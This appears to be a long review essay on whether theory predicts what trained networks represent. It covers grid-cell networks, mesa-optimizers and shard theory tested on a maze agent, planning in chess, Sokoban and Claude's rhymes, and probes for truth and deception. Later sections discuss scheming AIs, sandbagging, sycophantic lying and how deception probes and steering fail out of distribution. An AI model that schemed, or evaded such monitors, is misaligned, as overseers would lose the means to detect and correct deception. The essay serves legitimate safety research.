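A third prediction started from neuroscience. A grid cell in a rat's brain fires whenever the rat reaches one of many points on the floor that form a hexagonal lattice. Grid cells are grouped into modules. Cells in the same module have the same lattice, shifted by different amounts, and the lattice spacing differs between modules. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews strong evidence that these cells support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's own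 movements. For example, mice with disrupted grid cells do worse at it.

If a hexagonal code is the best one for path integration, artificial networks trained on that task should learn it too. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei reported that trained networks developed grid-like patterns, although many of the grids were square. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues then derived when such patterns should form, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019).

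In this set-up, the network receives the animal's velocity and must activate simulated place cells, each responding to its own spot on the floor. If all the place cells' responses have the same shape, the similarity between the correct outputs for two positions depends only on the gap between those positions. The best internal patterns are then waves, for the same reason that months produce waves in word embeddings. Which waves are strongest depends on the shape of the place cells' responses.

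Suppose each place cell responds with a narrow bump of excitation minus a wider bump of inhibition. Along one dimension, the strength of a wave with frequency k in this shape is proportional to

a exp(−s²k²/2) − b exp(−S²k²/2)

where s and S are the widths of the two bumps, and a and b set their strengths. With a = 1, b = 0.9, s = 1 and S = 2, the strength is 0.10 at k = 0, 0.48 at k = 1 and 0.14 at k = 2. Waves of one particular spacing therefore dominate. Without the inhibition, the strength is greatest at k = 0, which is no pattern at all. On a floor, waves of the favoured spacing can run in any direction. If activations can't be negative, the best combination is three waves at 60° to one another, which produce a hexagonal lattice.

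### Eleven thousand networks

The lattice in this derivation comes from the shape of the place cells, which the researcher chooses. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, 2022) tested how much the results depended on such choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated square room 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser and form of the output. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which favoured the original claim.

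Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single grid-like unit was enough for a network to count. Networks that reported position as coordinates, or through place cells shaped like simple bumps, did not develop grids. Grids depended on one specific output, in which inhibition surrounded each bump.

Even the exact formula for that output mattered. The earlier papers described a difference of two bell curves, but their code used a slightly different formula. When Schaeffer and colleagues searched closely among differences of bell curves in the range where the theory allows grids, one run in 1,086 did better than networks using the formula in the code. Two more runs with the same settings but different random starting weights failed.

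The grids also lacked important features of real ones. Each network learned only one module, and its spacing depended on the width the researchers had chosen for the simulated place cells. Real place cells vary in width and often respond to several spots. Giving the simulated cells these properties eliminated the grids without making the networks worse at tracking position. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that such models would almost certainly not have predicted grid cells if biologists hadn't already found them, which would mean the original results accommodated a known finding rather than predicting it.

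### The replies

In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) extended the derivation and listed non-negative activity and inhibition around each place cell as essential conditions. They reported that the same conditions produced hexagonal patterns in three different architectures. One of these didn't track position, which supports their mathematics but weakens the link between hexagonal patterns and path integration.

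*Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, by Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), describes and answers a separate reply by Sorscher and colleagues. Sorscher and colleagues had argued that their theory already accounted for the failures, that grids were robust to the width of the place cells, and that simple bumps could produce grids with suitable settings. Their critics answered that the reply had tested widths only from 11 to 13 cm, whereas grids often disappeared between 8 and 20 cm. They also found that the new code for simple bumps used a more elaborate network and randomly switched off half the relevant units during training. Removing that step, or changing the optimiser or the learning rate, eliminated the grids, though the networks still tracked position well.

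Both sides agree that the shape of the output matters, but they disagree about whether a result that needs a particular shape can explain grid cells. It could, if real place cells had that shape. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that the grids in brains probably have a different origin from those in the trained networks.

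### When a grid is the best code

Dorrell and Whittington argue that the field now largely agrees on a more careful version. Grid cells aren't the most efficient code for position alone. A grid cell responds identically at every point of its lattice, and all the other cells in its module confuse the same points. Their advantage is in updating. Within a module, a step north always moves the activity from one cell to the same next cell, wherever the animal is. Dorrell and Whittington express this requirement as

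g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

where g(x) is the code for position x, and the matrix W depends on the step Δx but not on the position. They then computed the best codes when neurons are scarce and activity can't be negative. The answer also depends on whether the objective rewards codes that only a non-linear decoder can read.

| Objective | No path integration | Path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Suits a linear decoder | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
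| Suits a non-linear decoder | Cells that respond at several scattered spots | Several modules of grid cells |

With plenty of neurons, place cells are best in all four cases. Path integration therefore helps explain grid cells, but only together with several other conditions. Some networks, including ones that Schaeffer's group trained later, develop several modules when trained with suitable versions of these conditions.

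A network with the right lattices may still use them differently from a brain. Some standard recurrent networks track position with cells that respond in parallel stripes, and can do this without their grid cells. In the leading models of the brain, which match measured connections between neurons, the grid cells track position.

Schaeffer and colleagues trace the original mistake to assuming that an objective has only one solution. Many different networks can minimise the same error, and a brain and an artificial network may reach different solutions because their constraints and ways of learning differ. The researchers expect predictions to work better for the information a task requires than for the behaviour of single neurons. Their results fit this, since all the networks that solved the task encoded position, but very few did so with a grid.

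## Predictions about goals and planning inside trained agents

In reinforcement learning, a network chooses an agent's actions, and training strengthens whatever led to reward. Researchers have made two well-known predictions about how a trained network makes these choices. One is that it searches for the best way to reach a single goal, and the other is that it has a collection of goals that different situations trigger.

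### Why training might produce a planner

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider networks that run their own optimisation algorithm. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the procedure that trains it the base optimizer. By their definition, an optimizer searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. An image classifier doesn't normally qualify, because it doesn't search for anything when it labels a picture, even though optimisation produced it.

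Training can shape good responses to each kind of situation directly, or it can build a procedure that works out a good response when the situation arises. Suppose training has P bits of optimisation power, where each bit halves the set of networks it might settle on. It spends x bits on a search procedure, which then contributes f(x) bits in every situation, and divides the rest among N kinds of situation. Each kind then receives

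f(x) + (P − x)/N

If P = 100 and f(x) = √x, the best x is N²/4, up to the limit of 100. Training should put 1 bit into search when there are 2 kinds of situation, 25 bits when there are 10, and all 100 when there are 20 or more. Varied training should therefore favor networks that search. A search procedure can also be much shorter than a long list of responses, so a training process biased towards simple networks would favor search too.

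The conclusion depends on f, which nobody has measured for a real network. If a search procedure is useless until training has put 200 bits into it, training with only 100 bits will never build one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore ask when learned algorithms will be optimizers, and don't claim that all of them will be. They also ask what objective a learned optimizer would have, since it may differ from the training objective.

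If a network is a mesa-optimizer, a researcher who examines its internals should find an objective that stays the same across situations, candidate actions or outcomes, and a step that compares them by that objective. Editing the objective should redirect the agent in every situation.

### Goals triggered by context

Under shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed in 2022, a trained agent should instead contain several shards, each roughly a set of circuits that pushes behaviour towards something in particular. *Shard Theory*, an introductory page, explains that reward strengthens the circuits of the shard that earned it, which makes that shard more likely to trigger on similar inputs. An agent rewarded for reaching red exits on the right-hand side of mazes might acquire one tendency to go right and another to approach red things. A researcher should then be able to find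 separate circuits, each active in situations that resemble its past successes, and edit one without disturbing the others.

The two predictions are harder to tell apart than they sound. According to the theory, shards in large networks can be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another, so a shard might well plan. A planner with one fixed objective can also look as though it is switching goals. Suppose an agent values a piece of cheese at 10 and a corner of the maze at 8, and each step of delay cuts the value by 10%. If the cheese is four steps away and the corner two, the cheese is worth 6.6 and the corner 6.5, so the agent goes for the cheese. If the cheese is two steps further away, it is worth only 5.3, so the agent heads for the corner even though its objective is the same. To rule out a fixed objective like this one, researchers need to find that an agent's choices depend on something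 the objective ignores.

### Forecasts about a maze-solving mouse

The best-documented test used an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every point of an image. The network takes the whole maze as input and has no memory. In training, the mouse started at the bottom left and earned a reward of 10 for reaching cheese placed at random within the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. The agent learned to do this reliably. When the researchers later put cheese anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right instead. This is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent but pursues something its trainers didn't intend.

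Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, led a team that examined this network. The team members privately recorded predictions as they worked. After the first round of experiments, but before releasing any results, they published a questionnaire. In one question, they described three accounts of the agent's goals and asked readers to assign them probabilities totaling 100%. Four readers gave numerical answers.

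| Reader | A single objective that it plans over | Several goals triggered by context | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Another reader, who had heard a little about the results, gave no figures but said a single objective would be surprising. Reader D had recently studied a network trained on a related game.

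The options were loosely worded. The first required planning only "in some reasonable sense", and the questionnaire gave no criterion for settling the matter. A separate question asked whether the team "will conclude" that the network combined a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one, and Reader A replied "conclude what you want". Other questions were much more precise. One asked whether editing at most 0.01% of the activations could easily send the mouse to a range of destinations in at least three quarters of mazes, and readers gave probabilities from 1% to 40%.

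This network was also unlikely to contain a planner, because a search usually repeats a step many times and the network has a fixed number of layers and no memory that would let it continue a search. Failing to find a planner in it is weak evidence about agents whose design suits search.

### What drew the mouse to the cheese

The team published its main results in March 2023 as *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. It focused on mazes with a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. A statistical model fitted to several thousand mazes used four distances to predict whether the mouse would take the cheese. On new mazes, the model was right 83.3% of the time, compared with 69.1% for always guessing yes.

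| Distance | Effect of a greater distance | What the team had expected |
|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, in a straight line | Less likely to take the cheese | The same |
| Decision square to cheese, along the path | Less likely | The same |
| Cheese to top-right corner, in a straight line | Less likely (the strongest effect) | The same |
| Decision square to top-right corner, in a straight line | More likely | The opposite |

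The prediction in the first row was the riskiest. A mouse can't walk through walls, so an agent that sought only to get its reward soon would consider path length and ignore straight-line distance. Turner expected cheese that looked close to trigger cheese-seeking even when the path was long. Before the project began, he had proposed testing for this effect while controlling for path length.

The predicted effect was present but small. In the follow-up paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis more carefully because the distances are strongly correlated, which can even reverse the apparent direction of an effect. They used only the three distances whose effects kept the same direction across 2,000 random splits of the data. Predictions from these distances were 82.4% accurate, compared with 71.4% for always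 guessing yes in that set of mazes. Leaving out the straight-line distance to the cheese lowered accuracy only to 81.7%. In 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, the effect had the predicted direction in nine, disappeared in three and reversed in one.

The same analysis dropped the distance whose effect the team had got wrong. On its own, that distance predicted the mouse's choices no better than always guessing yes, so the surprising result was probably a statistical artefact and the team's error may have been minor.

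The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered far more, and accuracy dropped to 75.9% without it. This is also a problem for the agent with fixed values for cheese and corner, which would compare the paths to each and ignore the straight-line distance between them. Shard theory easily explains the effect, since the cheese had always been near the corner when the mouse was rewarded. But the effect may only mean that the network is worse at detecting cheese in parts of the maze where it never appeared during training.

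The team had also expected two goals, cheese and corner. In some mazes the mouse settled at neither, stopping well below the top-right block, and the team at first dismissed these cases as exceptions. It later decided that the agent's goals were richer than the two it had assumed. Shard theory had led the team to expect more than one goal, but it didn't predict how many there would be or what they all were.

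Turner also argued that if training strictly selected goals that maximise reward, it shouldn't have produced a separate pull towards the top-right block. Heading there doesn't earn full reward even in training, because the mouse still has to find the cheese once it arrives. One reader doubted that anybody held such a strict view, because it implies that training would almost always produce a network that memorised its data. Hubinger and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that view, since they expect that a learned objective may differ from the training objective.

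### Moving the target

A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, arranged in 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, Mini and colleagues saw positive values that moved with the cheese. To test what these channels did, they replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. If the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases. If it was in a different place, the move changed in 40%. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the location of the cheese, although other features of the maze also have some effect.

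By setting a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, the team could often make the mouse head towards the matching part of the maze. Turner had a hunch this would work, but tried it before writing down a prediction.

It didn't work everywhere. The paper measures success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct route:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)^(1/t)

In 13×13 mazes, the average probability of taking each correct step toward the target was 0.647 with one edited activation and 0.695 with an edit in all 11 channels. On a ten-step route, those averages give the mouse about a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance, respectively, of reaching the target without a wrong step, though a mouse that wanders can still arrive. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the team had evidently missed some of the circuits involved. *Paper*, the post announcing these measurements,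 reports that redirection gets harder as the target moves away from the route to the top-right corner.

When a reader asked for figures, Turner estimated off the cuff that editing about 11 activations would bring the mouse to the top left half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. If that estimate is right, the forecast about a range of destinations in three quarters of mazes would probably fail, though nobody has formally resolved it.

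The team also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the activations for a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector at every step cut the typical probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. In effect, the mouse usually acted as if the cheese were not there. But adding the vector did almost nothing, and subtracting it in another maze worked only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. These results suggest that the vector did not represent a general desire for cheese, since adding such a vector should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly, and it should have worked in any maze.

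One reader asked why the team called channel 55 part of a motivation, when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually come down to simple operations like this one, so changing where the agent locates the cheese changes what it is motivated to do. He may be right about the mechanism, but the reader also made the practical point that editing the beliefs of an agent that makes complicated plans wouldn't give anyone reliable control over what it does.

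*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* studied the last convolutional layer of the same network, where many channels encode a direction, such as "go up" or "go left". These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the top-right block, and often lead to the top right when it isn't. So the network encodes a location halfway through its layers and a direction near the end, but no one has found it comparing possible routes in the layers between.

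### What became of the forecasts

Turner published three dated sets of probabilities. They concern the usefulness of editing activations, not the number of goals in the maze network.

| Claim about editing by adding or subtracting vectors | Early in the project | 4 March 2023 | 9 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| It works at least as well as a more elaborate published method | 70% | 40% | 60% |
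| It can quickly remove or modify a language model's values | 60% | 35% | 65% |

The first drop in probability came partly because several other vectors had failed in the maze network, and the rise came from results the team hadn't yet released. Adding vectors has since become a common way to steer language models. Turner later called himself "extremely prescient" and recalled a 60% credence that the technique would be "a big deal" for them. The record, which anyone can check, shows that his claim was narrower and that he had cut its probability to 35% a week before publishing.

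The team also promised to publish a review of its own predictions but apparently never did. Turner's list of posts on the project includes only the questionnaire, the main results, a post on steering the mouse to the top right, and the statistical analysis. Readers know only the predictions that the team chose to mention alongside its results, some right and some wrong, so they can't work out how often the team was right overall.

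### Look-ahead in chess

Better evidence of planning comes from games where a good move depends on later ones. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the transformer inside the chess program Leela. Leela normally combines this network with an ordinary search through possible moves. The researchers switched the search off, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass.

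The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles in which the right move works only because of a particular follow-up, and altered each position slightly so that the move was no longer right. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered position into the original. This made little difference for most squares, but copying the square where the player's second move would land made the network much less likely to choose the correct first move. In positions where the network had settled on a single best line, a simple probe could predict that second move with 92% accuracy.

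The network therefore uses information about a later move to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues picked puzzles that call for looking ahead, so the result doesn't show how often the network does this in ordinary play. It also doesn't show that the network compares several lines of play, as a mesa-optimizer would.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network to play it by reinforcement learning. Like the maze network, it is convolutional, but it also has a memory and repeats its computation several times for each move. The network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move, which suggested that it was planning, though nobody had built a planner into it.

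In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) looked for the plans by training linear probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these readings form a map of the intended route. The map improved as the network repeated its computation, and better routes replaced ones that would have failed.

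They then used the probes' directions to write a different route into the activations. In levels with both a short and a long route, they could make the agent take the long one. This is a stronger test than moving the mouse's cheese, because the researchers changed the steps but not the destination.

Taufeeque and colleagues later traced part of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some weights extend paths forwards from a box, and others extend them backwards from a marked square. When paths compete, the network keeps the stronger one. This resembles a standard search method, except that the network handles each box separately and has no single representation of the whole position.

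The Sokoban agent is the closest match so far to what Hubinger and colleagues described. It was trained on a very large number of different levels, the condition under which they expected search to be useful. This result doesn't confirm their formula, because nobody has varied the number of levels to see when search appears.

### Rhymes in a language model

Language models may plan ahead even though they produce one token at a time. A poet who starts a line without a rhyme in mind often gets stuck, so training a model to predict poetry well should reward choosing the rhyme early.

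Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before the model wrote the first word of its second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Without intervention, the model wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green".

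The researchers report that they set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. This is one of the few clear cases in which interpretability researchers have reported that their expectation was wrong. The intervention shows that the model picks a later word and shapes the words before it to fit, but not that it works out those earlier words in advance.

### Targets, plans and objectives

People often use "goal" for three different things. A represented target is an outcome encoded in the activations, such as a place in a maze or a word at the end of a line, and editing that encoding changes what the agent does. A computed plan is a set of intermediate steps that the network represents before taking them. A stable objective is whatever the agent uses to choose among targets and plans, provided it stays the same when the situation changes.

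The maze and poetry experiments are good evidence that networks represent targets. The Sokoban experiments are good evidence that a network computes a plan, and the chess network at least represents one later move and uses it. Neither these experiments nor the theorem that recovers a world model from an agent's choices shows that an agent has a stable objective.

The Sokoban agent consistently pushes boxes onto marked squares, but it may have no separate representation of that goal. The preference could be built into the weights that extend paths backwards from those squares, just as a chess program can move knights correctly without storing a description of the rule. Researchers could test for a separate representation by looking for a part of the network that they can edit to make the agent plan equally well for a different outcome, such as keeping every box off the marked squares, and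 checking that the same edit works in all kinds of levels. People who argue that a trained AI would scheme usually assume that it has a stable, separately represented goal, whether they argue from the number of possible goals or from the simplicity of some of them.

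## What these arguments can support in a safety claim

Claims about AI safety often depend on an unstated prediction about what a model represents. For example, a company that plans to use a probe to detect when its model is lying assumes that the model's lies have something in common that the probe can read. The table lists the unstated prediction behind five such claims.

| Safety claim | What it assumes about representations |
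|---|---|
| A probe will detect deception | Different kinds of deception share a direction, and the probe has found it |
| Adding a vector will make the model honest | The model uses that direction when it decides what to write |
| A search through the model's features found nothing dangerous | The list of features is complete |
| The model has no hidden plan, because none appears in its workspace | Plans have to pass through the workspace |
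| A trained AI would probably scheme | It has a stable, separately represented goal, and training selects goals roughly in proportion to their number or simplicity |

Nobody has produced a complete list of features. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that sparse-autoencoder features labelled as deception did not prevent clear cases of strategic lying. In the workspace study, models could do some tasks without relying on the workspace. Researchers have tested the premises about truth and deception most thoroughly.

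### Truth as a consistent direction

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out what a model knows even when its output is false. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may learn to make errors the raters can't detect. Burns and colleagues argued that such a model could still represent truth internally, because truth is useful for many tasks. They also argued that the probabilities this representation gives to a statement and its negation should add up to 1, because exactly one of the two is true, and that few other features have this property.

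Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word. A linear probe then gives the two statements probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average of

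L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term rewards consistency and the second rewards confidence. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly consistent, but its loss is 0.25. The method uses no human labels.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models with prompts full of wrong answers. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. A lie detector needs this kind of result, but the consistency condition can't establish which end of the direction means "true". The researchers scored both readings and kept the more accurate one, although they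 also describe a way to choose without labels.

### Other features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property is present and the reverse when it is absent. A truth direction should be consistent in this way, but many other features are too.

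The proof doesn't show that a linear probe could compute every such property, or that training would find it. In practice, the probe learns whichever suitable feature is most prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS therefore assumes knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

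Farquhar and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. Their prompts asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many CCS probes learned to identify the random word perfectly, and accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In a more realistic version, the prompt stated whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

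In a third experiment, Alice's opinion had to be inferred from examples in the prompt. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the examples showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies. They differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues say they don't know whether the probes tracked Alice's beliefs. In the film experiment, a probe could have succeeded by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. They also found that CCS mostly agreed with a standard method that finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency, so the logical argument may have contributed little to the original success.

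### Deception probes outside their training data

Many researchers instead train probes on labelled examples of honesty and deception. They usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive example higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained a probe on simple facts, with instructions telling the model to be honest or deceptive. The probe averaged 0.689 on ten other deception datasets. It scored 0.374, worse than guessing, on a set where the model was under pressure to lie about facts it knew. Probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation among 2,000 probes. Picking the best wording for each dataset after seeing the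 results raised the average to 0.797, but a safety team facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have those results.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) reports a similar drop in a model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on new examples of the training task, but the best scored only 0.722 on two other datasets combined. Four probes scored above 0.95 on the dataset in which, as in training, the honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions. No probe scored above 0.706 on the other dataset, in which the answers differed.

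A lower score on new data doesn't necessarily mean that the probe has learned the wrong thing, because the new data may contain less information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adjusts for this with a floor, which is the score that simple properties of the input already allow, and a ceiling, the best score the full input allows:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe score of 0.6 is 83% of the way from floor to ceiling if the floor is 0.1 and the ceiling 0.7, but only 13% if they are 0.55 and 0.95. In a test where Garg could calculate both limits, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but its position in the range rose from 78% to 82%. Garg also re-examined well-known probes for geography, Othello boards, truth and user demographics. The input text alone largely explained some of the results, while others held up.

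For deception, the main problem is that a probe can learn a direction that doesn't work on new data, not that the activations lose the information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets. It scored 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on those datasets, using 100 directions taken from the role-playing data, scored between 0.869 and 0.950, so the activations contained information that the original probe did not use.

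Limiting the original probe to 8 to 15 well-chosen directions closed most of the gap, but choosing them required labelled examples of the new deception. When a language model chose directions from written descriptions instead, the probe achieved 78% of the possible improvement on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

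A larger model doesn't remove the problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on a 70-billion-parameter model transferred well among five kinds of truth, including logical, fictional and ethical truth. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. Chat training seems to have made this worse, since probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy before chat training and 0.62 afterwards. A probe that works on one version of a model may therefore need testing again on the next.

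Truth probes can fail even on simple factual statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France". In some early layers, these probes ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, although they worked in the middle layers. When checking a statement required arithmetic or counting, truth directions appeared later in the network and were less reliable.

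By contrast, *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe transferred perfectly between lies about geography, science and history in a small model. It used only 12 facts from each field and acknowledges that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the lies.

Probes usually do better when they are trained on several kinds of data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes trained only on questions about common misconceptions did little better than chance on other question sets, and that adding a second dataset improved them considerably in chat models. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on all of them. These results show that one probe can cover many known kinds of deception, but a safety claim usually requires it to cover kinds that nobody has collected data on yet.

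### What the model knows and what a person would believe

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu raised a problem called eliciting latent knowledge, which more labels don't solve. Suppose we train a system, called a reporter, to read a model's activations and answer questions about what the model knows. It could learn to translate the model's knowledge, or to predict what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence.

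A model monitoring a laboratory freezer might infer from the power readings that the samples are thawing, even though the display is stuck at −80 °C. A reporter that translates the model's internal representation would answer that the samples are thawing, while one that predicts human belief would answer that they are frozen. The two reporters give the same answer in every training case where people understand the situation, so the labels can't distinguish them. If people were fooled in a few cases and mislabelled them, training would favor the reporter that predicts human belief.

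A probe is a very simple reporter, so it has the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because those beliefs help predict what people write. Such beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that we have no well-defined way to label what a model knows, as opposed to what we know or think it knows.

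Ying and colleagues tried to separate truth from expectation by asking the model to pretend to be dishonest and counting true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked only truth would rank these examples backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked whether a statement defied expectations would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths scored close to chance, so they seem not to have tracked either property cleanly. The probe trained on all the datasets did well here too, which suggests that its direction doesn't simply represent truth, although Ying and colleagues describe it as a general truth direction.

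### Counting possible goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether training might produce a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith finds that much of the case for expecting schemers rests on a counting argument. Few goals match what the trainers intended, but many more would give an AI a reason to want power, and an AI with any of those goals could earn high reward as a means to power. If training produces a goal that leads to high reward, it will probably be one of these.

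The simplicity argument has the further premise that training tends to favor simple solutions. Since almost any ambitious goal would make an AI perform well, training can produce one that is easy to represent, while the intended goal may be complicated. Carlsmith considers the counting argument a serious source of concern but finds the simplicity argument less persuasive, partly because the difference in simplicity seems small.

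In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who had helped to develop shard theory, replied that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks fail to generalise. Suppose a network has learned to sort its training images into two classes and then sees 20 new ones. It could label them in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, and only one is entirely correct. If training picked one of these at random, the network would get about half the new images right. Real networks often do far better, so training evidently doesn't pick among possible behaviours at random.

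One answer is to give simpler solutions more weight. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a solution halves its weight. Replacing a rule's answers on the 20 new images with an arbitrary list takes 20 bits for the list and perhaps 5 more for the instruction to use it. Each of the million or so altered rules then has 1/2²⁵ of the original rule's weight. Together they have 1/32 of its weight, so under this weighting networks should generalise.

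This answer makes counting usable as a method, but the conclusion about schemers now depends on how many bits it takes to describe each kind of goal in a real network, which nobody has measured. Carlsmith's doubts about the size of the difference in bits therefore matter to both arguments.

Another answer is that a schemer would generalise too. It would do well on new tasks as long as that served its purposes, so the success of ordinary networks is weak evidence about goals. The maze-solving mouse, for example, could still navigate new mazes but did not pursue the intended goal. This is a good reply to the claim that generalisation rules out schemers, but it gives no reason to think that schemers are likely.

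A count of possible goals also leaves out how training selects among them, just as the symmetry argument about the residual stream left out the Adam optimizer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls the case that training may produce deceit or power-seeking "vague theoretical arguments". He sympathises with both those who find them compelling and those who find them laughable.

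### When steering fails

If a model did tend to deceive, its developers might try to correct it by steering, which means adding a vector to its activations as it runs. This vector is usually the average activation on examples that show some behaviour minus the average on examples that don't.

Steering can work on average and still push the model the wrong way on some prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors on 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions. If one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), the average difference, (0.5, 0.5), is 45° away from both. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of examples overlapped little along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering becomes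 unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of the behaviour.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) presents a way to predict whether steering will work before trying it. The method applies the model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer and scores how often the top word is the right answer. Across 24 concepts, the highest score at any layer had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering, depending on the model. For continents, the score peaked at about 0.7, and steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.77 in one model. For whether a number is odd or even, the score stayed below 0.05, and steering had almost no effect.

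Billa distinguishes three situations:

- If the output step can already read the concept, simple steering works.
- If only a trained non-linear probe can recover the concept, simple steering fails, although more elaborate methods may work.
- If the probe can't recover it either, no method can work.

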